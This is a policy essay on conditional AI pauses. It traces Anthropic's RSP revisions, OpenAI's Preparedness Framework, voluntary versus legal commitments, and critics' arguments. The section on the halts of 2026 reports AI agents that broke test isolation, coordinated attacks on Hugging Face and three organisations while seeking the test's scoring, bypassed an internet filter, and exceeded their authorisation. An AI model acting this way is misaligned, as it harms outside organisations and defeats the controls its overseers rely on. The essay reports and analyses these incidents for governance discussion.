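METR estimates the original GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes. Under the faster trends, negotiations for a treaty that takes four years would have had to begin before GPT-4 existed.

The calculation treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that this is wrong for short tasks. For an AI, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The main example is mostly unaffected because it starts at 38 minutes. But a model with an 8-minute horizon may be nearly as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, so a government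 that waited for a particular figure in that range would be relying on a weak measure of capability.

Tidy test tasks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. He also finds that the task length at which OpenAI's systems succeed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts predicted. If he is right, negotiators have more time than the table suggests, though they have less if AI keeps speeding up its own development, since the table assumes a constant rate. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's horizon. If horizons double every four months, the best models' horizon would have grown by about half during METR's 11 weeks at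 Anthropic.

Nobody knows whether 40-hour tasks are anywhere near the danger point, which is the largest omission in this calculation. The 40-hour figure only makes the calculation concrete, and a regulator would have to justify it.

A treaty with either kind of pause would take time to set up, which is a reason to start negotiating early. The researcher gave Manheim this reason for wanting to push for a conditional pause straight away. Manheim still wanted a blanket ban on very large models until there was a system for judging them, because he did not think anyone could say clearly how much risk was too much. The researcher answered that banning anything more powerful than GPT-4 was itself a judgement about how much risk was too much.

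The choice between a conditional and an unconditional pause would matter most if a treaty took effect well before models reached the trigger, because the conditional version would let training continue until they did. If talks began too late and models passed the trigger before the treaty took effect, both versions would stop training on the same day, except that the conditional version would exempt developers who already had the required safeguards.

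## Have companies kept their promises to pause at a threshold?

No treaty yet requires a pause when a set threshold is reached, so the evidence on how conditional pauses work comes from the companies that promised them. Several companies have reached thresholds they set for themselves. They usually added safeguards and carried on, which their policies allowed. Anthropic made the most explicit promise to pause, but withdrew it in February 2026 before having to keep it. Companies did stop some training in the summer of 2026, but mostly because their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

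### Anthropic's pause clause, version by version

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at ASL-2. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would have to tighten its security and define the warning signs of ASL-4. It promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

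Anthropic's rules left it little room to justify taking risks by pointing to its competitors. In a footnote on how to measure a model's risk, it ruled out comparisons with other companies' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would consider loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. A commercial rival that merely took fewer precautions would hardly have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

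In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

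The 2024 version kept a pause clause. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. But its chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need stronger measures.

Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluations was too immature for it to determine how big a buffer should be. It stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger because it had decided that the abilities it first tested for did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The policy became stricter in one way, which was that Anthropic would treat a model as above a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

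Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. In May, the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. That argument may be right, but people will be suspicious of a company that relaxes a requirement in the month it has to meet it. After these changes, Anthropic still introduced its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

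Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says, for instance, that a developer whose AI could automate the work of large research teams should make a strong argument that not even a hostile state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. But in the April revision, Anthropic says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

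| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model comes close to the next safety level before the security measures are ready | No exception short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model in training is as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and the security isn't ready | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards |
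| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic has a highly capable model and either a clear lead or only careful rivals, and its own safety case or safeguards fall short | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead |

In the last row, a "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions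 are as good as theirs.

That leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that worries most people who want a pause. Anthropic has no duty to delay in such a race. Even when it has a clear lead, its duty ends when it loses that lead, whether or not the model is safe, as in Scott Alexander's "surgical pause".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists among the abandoned commitments one "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous". Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the April text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But any company is free to pause, and the 2023 clause was meant to remove that choice.

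### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic's main reason for changing its promise is that the danger depends on what all the developers do. The company argues that if one developer paused to work on safety while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with other developers.

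In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

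The company also found that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

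Anthropic points out that it could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It deserves some credit for not doing this, since outsiders might not have noticed for years.

Still, the reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade governments, but the policy still worked inside the company because Anthropic added the safeguards in doubtful cases. The discovery that some safeguards might be out of reach is more awkward. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could build more capable models faster than it could protect them, and it gave up the promise when this began to look likely. If pausing alone would do no good, Anthropic was right to change course, but then it should not have made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors.

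*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, reports another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Removing those consequences may well lead to more honest reports. But any company that promises to pause and judges its own models has the same incentive, and its reason to deceive itself is strongest when the promise matters most.

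### The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

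The Seoul commitments make no exception for what competitors do, so they are hard to reconcile with a policy that lets Anthropic continue development because its rivals are continuing. But signatories set their own thresholds and can change them, so a company can raise its threshold and still technically comply. Signatories also face no penalty for breaking the commitments.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if it rated high or lower with its safeguards in place. A revision in April 2025 kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The revision required OpenAI to halt further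 development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are somewhat tighter than those Anthropic set in 2024, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. By the spring of 2025, both companies could cite a less careful rival as grounds for weakening their precautions.

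### What happened when models reached the thresholds

Anthropic's first real test came in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards in time, so it turned them on and released the model without having to pause.

Supporters hoped an RSP would work this way, and there is some evidence that the policy made a difference. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with weapons. Its security team got more staff after telling managers that it could not meet the new requirements without them. However, Anthropic could afford these safeguards, so this episode is little evidence of what the company would have done if it could not afford them.

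Later thresholds required more judgement. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for models that significantly help expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that the model had not crossed this threshold. Both can be true, because a model could help such people a good deal without making such weapons possible. But it is hard for an outsider to tell what result would have led to the opposite decision.

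OpenAI reached its highest threshold in September. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, as a precaution. On 7 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. In the 2025 framework, Critical roughly meant that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model for cyber capability, and it began releasing the model two days later.

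The released version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The release began 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed its framework, which required a halt only until adequate safeguards existed. But OpenAI itself had defined the danger, tested for it and approved the safeguards. It was also about to change the framework. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

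Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. Because the gains multiply, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at twice that rate brings an 81-fold increase. Under the 2023 policy, an equally serious threshold would have required a pause unless the matching safeguards were ready. Under the April 2026 text, crossing the threshold means that Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and must then consider what its competitors are doing. With OpenAI and Google so close, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up, and just as unlikely to be sure that all its competitors are careful. If it can't establish either, the policy lets it continue.

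### The halts of 2026

Companies stopped work in 2026, and some of the halts were larger than any their thresholds had triggered. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test would be scored.

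OpenAI responded by stopping some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reports that for two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

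On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed the filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

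A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| What stopped | How long | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra without stricter controls | From 7 August | A preset threshold: OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
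| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | An incident: the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Incidents: break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | An incident: an agent evaded internet controls, or agents probed government sites |
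| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | An internal test of the model's behaviour, with no known preset threshold |

Only the first of these followed from a threshold the company had published in advance, and it was partial, since work that met the new controls could continue. The threshold may also not fully explain the decision. OpenAI announced it less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that discovery must have influenced how seriously the company took the risk.

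The other halts all followed from what models had done, whereas the thresholds mostly measure what a model could do if it tried. A trigger based only on capabilities would therefore not have produced most of these halts. In 2026 the companies learned about their models' behaviour largely by accident, and other people bore the consequences.

The halts also weaken the argument that competition prevents a company from pausing alone. OpenAI stopped important training while its competitors carried on, and still began releasing its flagship model on 3 September. Anthropic also released new models that month, after its own pause. But the halts lasted only a few weeks, and the companies had strong selfish reasons to stop because they could be blamed for further break-ins. Nobody has yet shown that a company would pause for a year over a danger that had not hurt anyone.

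### Was a unilateral pause ever the intent?

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop RSPs, joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked him the most popular question he had collected on Twitter, which was at what capability threshold Anthropic would halt. Speaking for himself and not for the company, Karnofsky said that no capability threshold would settle it for him, because a very capable AI might be safe. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he wasn't sure, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether the world would take the warning seriously or laugh and carry on racing.

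He also rejected the belief that RSPs committed companies to stop regardless of what others did. "That was never the intent," he said, pointing to the exception for careless rivals in the original METR material. He wanted the policies to push companies to prepare safeguards, embarrass them if they fell short, and give regulators something to build on.

Karnofsky is right about METR, but Anthropic did not include the exception in its first policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes the company's RSP as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of them. People could reasonably read this as a promise to pause alone. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic at the time, so his account may accurately describe what he and METR intended but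 not what Anthropic promised.

Karnofsky conceded much of this. He said that many policies either committed to pausing unilaterally or had been read that way, and that some companies had made commitments they may have believed at the time but would not keep. He thought it would be wrong for Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier while others went ahead. He said the next generation of RSPs needed "to get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP did this seven months later, and GovAI says Karnofsky led its development. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, and told listeners that they need not trust any AI company.

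He had not expected revisions to be so painful, or people to treat each change as a betrayal. He and METR had wanted companies to publish an imperfect policy and improve it, as they do with their products. That is a sensible way to develop a policy, but a policy revised this way cannot bind the company. People who relied on a promise to pause have no substitute when the company changes it, unlike customers, who can buy another product if they dislike a revision.

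### What a law would change

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had reached a similar view of voluntary promises some months before the interview. In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* in early 2025, he agreed with the title only for RSPs enforced by international regulation. He doubted that companies would stop voluntarily and stay stopped until they reached a reasonable level of safety, but he still considered purely voluntary policies useful if a company was transparent about when it would proceed without reaching that level.

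Greenblatt was not optimistic about getting the law. He saw no likely way to get even 80 per cent of companies to adopt reasonable policies, which governments could then enforce, in the time he thought was left. The European Union's AI Act came closest to what he wanted, but he doubted that the EU had enough leverage over the big technology companies to make it last. Events over the following year supported his doubts about voluntary policies. Anthropic, which had gone furthest, never settled what ASL-4 would require before it abandoned the levels as a way of defining future safeguards.

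A binding law would address the reason Anthropic and Karnofsky give for not pausing, because it would also stop competitors within its reach. But a regulator would face the same ambiguous biology tests as Anthropic. If finding that a model was dangerous automatically led to a compulsory halt, developers would also have even more reason to avoid finding out. Lawmakers who copied the companies' thresholds would miss the kind of behaviour that caused most of the halts in 2026, unless they added a trigger for incidents.

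Existing laws borrow from RSPs but don't settle these questions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Developers still write their own frameworks, though, and may promise less if they can be fined for breaking their promises. Anthropic covers such legal duties in a separate document and keeps its RSP voluntary.

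The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The companies propose their own criteria for "acceptable", which European officials can challenge. No regulator has yet ordered a company to stop a frontier training run, either alone or along with all its competitors.

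## Do conditional schemes legitimise the race they are meant to restrain?

Voluntary promises to pause did not bind the companies that made them for long. Some supporters of an immediate halt think such promises are harmful, because a company that promises to stop later is in effect asking for permission to continue now, and governments that might have ended the race come to believe it is being supervised.

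Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made this charge in October 2023, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed pauses with politicians, investors and AI safety researchers, and kept meeting people who wanted AI progress to stop but thought it infeasible. To be taken seriously, these people campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about what they wanted. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, which they define as hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things".

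Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were their newest example. When they asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They wrote that the companies used the same argument against them. They singled out Paul Christiano for staying silent while companies used his idea to "safety-wash scaling". METR credits him with much of the design of RSPs.

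Siméon Campos, who was helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies, criticised RSPs as a method of risk management. He pointed out that the American nuclear regulator starts with a numerical limit. The builder must show that a reactor design is expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos thought an AI developer should likewise state the highest probability of disaster it would accept, for instance a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity. It should then search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate each risk, and keep making changes until the risks were below the limit.

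Anthropic's 2023 policy started from tests for a few abilities and did not say how much risk would remain if a model passed. For example, it described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. He found the first two alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the third. He also informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1 per cent, and some were as high as 5. Anthropic has since released ASL-3 systems and humanity has survived, but that would be the most likely outcome even if the risk were 5 per cent a year.

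Campos also attacked the exception that METR had suggested for companies with careless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that any developer could invoke it, because every developer thinks it is the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a few companies from controlling AI.

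The reader who defended the six-month pause under Evan Hubinger's post worried that RSPs "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumptions that scaling up to the next test carries only a trivial risk and that there is a long period in which a model sets off the tests but is still safe. If either assumption is false, a developer can follow its policy perfectly and still cause a catastrophe.

The charge of legitimising the race combines four claims, and some could be true even if the others are false:

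- Policymakers who hear about RSPs conclude that somebody is handling the risk.
- RSPs make a moratorium look extreme.
- Work on RSPs uses up effort and political attention that would otherwise go into law.
- RSPs presume that every pause is temporary.

### The case for asking for second best

Two days after Leahy and Alfour's post, Holden Karnofsky stated his real preference, as they had demanded. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. Governments would enforce the pause globally, and it would cover chips and algorithms as well as training. Developers might later scale up in small steps with further pauses between them, and the process could take decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 per cent if such AI arrived soon.

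He supported RSPs anyway because he expected a campaign for this pause to achieve something much weaker. A president might, for example, restrict training by an executive order that the next president would cancel. The overhang would then make development jump ahead, and the public would think the campaigners had raised a false alarm. RSPs could also win over people who found the danger remote or silly, and supporters could add more conditions later.

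Karnofsky recognised that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, but thought the danger was small. He reasoned that if regulation had strong political support, lawmakers would treat the companies' policies as a minimum, and if it didn't, a conditional pause would be better than nothing.

Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. But he considered the risk at the time low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to danger. He guessed that very good RSPs, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for law, because some companies would never adopt them and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose. He said he would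 have "significant reservations" about RSPs if there were evidence that they made regulation harder.

One reader of Leahy and Alfour defended this kind of campaigning by comparing it to that of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This deceives nobody unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Karnofsky and Christiano have not hidden their preference for a stop, at least since late October 2023. Leahy and Alfour had written that anyone who wanted a stop could very easily prove them wrong by saying so in public, and Karnofsky and Christiano did so within days.

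The comparison is weaker in other respects. A campaigner for $15 doesn't have to claim that anybody can live on $15, whereas the name "responsible scaling" implies that scaling under such a policy is responsible. Workers who get $15 can ask for $20 next year, but a government that adopts too weak a rule against extinction may not get a second chance. Anthropic is also in the position of an employer rather than a union. People assume that a union asking for $15 would like more, but they reasonably suspect that an employer offering $15 is trying to avoid paying $20.

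Another reader contrasted Leahy, who had consistently argued in public against scaling, with company executives who had been less open about their fears. Sam Altman of OpenAI had once described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But when senators asked him in May 2023 about his worst fear, he eventually said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Dario Amodei had implied on a podcast that the chance of disaster was between 10 and 25 per cent, but had not said so in his Senate testimony. A third reader explained much of the silence more simply, saying that many people at the companies did not believe AI progress should stop. Amodei, at least, said openly that he did not want a pause.

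### Did policymakers think the risk was handled?

The early descriptions of RSPs were too reassuring. The original text, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, says that adopting an RSP should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify when it's too dangerous to keep scaling". In the revised version a month later, METR wrote only that an RSP should "ideally" be a strong signal of how likely the developer was to do so. It added a warning that the argument for RSPs works only if the tests are accurate enough.

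The name also drew objections. Joe Collman, who commented on Hubinger's post, compared it to "responsible fishing policy", a phrase that suggests people can fish responsibly and will carry on fishing. He wanted the word "scaling" removed, and Campos proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong. He thought that even after a tenfold reduction in risk, people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction were not being responsible.

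In November 2023, Amodei presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, the text of his speech, he told them that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold each year and was "unlikely to slow down in the next few years". The forecast was reasonable, but his audience could have slowed that growth by law, and his own company was one of the few buying the computers. He also said that RSPs should be a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, so he was not suggesting that governments could leave the matter to the companies.

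There is less evidence that the companies' safety policies reassured policymakers. The British government did more than any other to promote these policies, and it still has no law specifically for frontier models. This is what the critics predicted, though Britain's wish to attract AI investment and stay on good terms with Washington explains it at least as well. California's legislature knew about the policies when it passed a much stricter bill in August 2024. The claim is mostly right about what the early documents implied, but nobody has shown that this misled a government into doing less.

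### Did a moratorium come to look extreme?

Here the critics can quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 6 October 2023, he explained the company's new policy on a podcast by the technology investor Logan Bartlett. The episode seems to be The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. Amodei described people at one extreme who wanted to build and release AI as fast as possible, and people at the other who were frightened of it. He had some sympathy with the frightened side, but said "the most extreme version" of its position was that developers should stop, either indefinitely or "for some specified period of time". He said this "doesn't make much sense to me either".

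By this standard, the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause was also extreme. In the same interview, Amodei praised his plan because it "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Leahy and Alfour wrote that he had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, which is very close to what he said.

The evidence against ARC Evals is weaker. Its original text offered RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who seek "things like moratoriums" and those who think it is too early to worry about catastrophes. It did not call either group extreme, though one critic claimed it had said this of moratorium supporters. When another reader asked for the passage, the critic admitted that the wording was imprecise, but still thought the text tried to place them at an extreme end of the spectrum. The phrase did put a moratorium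 at one end of the debate, as far from the sensible centre as indifference. But Karnofsky, who helped with the page's wording, and Christiano, who helped with the ideas behind it, both thought that a lasting global pause would reduce the risk further than RSPs, so the "middle ground" was between their own first choice and the view that there was nothing to worry about yet.

ARC Evals removed the phrase on 26 October, the day after Leahy and Alfour's post, and wrote instead that RSPs had "broad appeal".

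Campos made a related complaint about *We're Not Ready*, in which Karnofsky described RSPs as a robustly good compromise. Campos objected that the compromise included only people less worried than Karnofsky and ignored those more worried. Karnofsky replied that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the likeliest way to make progress. That may have been good politics, but his reply confirms that the compromise did not include supporters of a moratorium.

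Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought a strict pause, covering chips and algorithms and lasting perhaps 20 years, would be better than RSPs, and that RSPs would be considerably better than a weak pause. He suggested an easy remedy, which was that people who agreed about the strict pause should perhaps say so explicitly. A company loses nothing by doing this, since admitting that a global halt would be safer does not oblige it to halt alone.

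Even if RSPs pushed the idea of a moratorium to the fringe, it did not stay there. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, a stronger demand than in its 2023 letter, and in 2026 Amodei himself called for the industry to slow down. Campaigners for a moratorium may also have helped RSPs to succeed, whether or not they wanted to. One reader defended Leahy and Alfour by citing the "radical flank effect", in which a radical demand makes a milder one look moderate. Hubinger said he was very happy to see people making strong demands.

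### Do RSPs presume that a pause will end?

Hubinger argued that people who wanted a pause should get their condition for ending it written into RSPs. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that this misunderstood the 2023 letter. The letter's pause was to last until somebody had positively demonstrated that the next systems would be safe, and it did not depend on any particular capability.

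Aguirre objected most to the presumption that a pause would be temporary and that developers would lift it "once" they had the right safeguards. In his view, developers might never find safeguards for the next generation of systems, in which case nobody should build those systems. He also doubted that a company could decide this for itself, because competition would discourage it from pausing and, if it did pause, push it to resume as soon as possible. He therefore wanted developers to have to convince an outside body before they continued.

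This criticism is partly unfair to the idea of an RSP. METR's 2023 page and Hubinger's plan both allow for an indefinite pause, and PauseAI also calls its own pause temporary. But an indefinite pause is easy to overlook in a policy that is mainly about how to continue development. Collman noted that Anthropic's 2023 policy did not mention that a pause might have to last for years. He feared that safety researchers would accept an RSP believing it implied a long pause, and would discover too late that the company and its regulator read it differently.

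Aguirre's prediction about competition has held up well. Since Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the company's duty to delay can end if a rival catches up, and no outside body has to agree.

His criticism applies to any policy that a company enforces on itself, so most of it would not apply to a legally binding RSP with an independent judge. Collman had suggested a step in this direction, in which each company would publish one policy it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow if the others agreed. If the two were identical, he wrote, the company had got something wrong. Hubinger feared that antitrust law made such an agreement impossible without special government permission. Anthropic's 2026 policy does separate the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, so readers can at least see how much they differ.

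### From company policy to law

The critics' most serious claim is that RSPs took the place of regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that politicians pay attention to a problem only briefly, and that the British government, which was looking for something to show voters, might accept a weak answer from the companies and move on. The commenter also thought too many of the most talented people in AI safety were working on RSPs or at the companies, and too few on persuading the public and politicians.

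Christiano expected the opposite. He thought RSPs would show regulators what was practical, give them something to improve, and make it more respectable to say that AI development might require serious precautions. He said he had mostly promoted voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. METR hoped that several developers would adopt RSPs within months and that outsiders would then criticise and compare them. Regulators could eventually borrow the tested practices and hire the people who had run them. METR expected outsiders would probably demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

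The first step went roughly as METR had hoped. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei said that the other companies had all adopted similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's. He also said that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well", but the interview took place before Anthropic's models reached ASL-3 and the commitments became harder to keep.

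California then tried to make such policies compulsory. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety and security protocol, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred, and they largely did. In August, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It compared the required protocols to the policies that it, Google and OpenAI already had. It also pointed out that other developers had no such policies, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its policy.

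Anthropic was therefore using its RSP to argue for a law, as Christiano had predicted, though it had first asked for a weaker law. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, much as Campos had said about RSPs.

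SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is closer to existing company practice. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would legally require what Anthropic and others were already doing.

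In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This is the clearest case of a developer offering a voluntary commitment in place of a binding state rule. However, OpenAI did not offer its own Preparedness Framework as the substitute, and the European code is itself a way of complying with an EU law.

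The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban and resembles SB 53.

RSPs did not prompt the European Union to regulate AI, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. But the code of practice of July 2025, which explains how developers can comply with the act, borrows a good deal from RSPs. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, set risk tiers based mostly on what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must also search systematically for risks not on the code's list, as Campos wanted, although they don't have to estimate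 the probability of the harm numerically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

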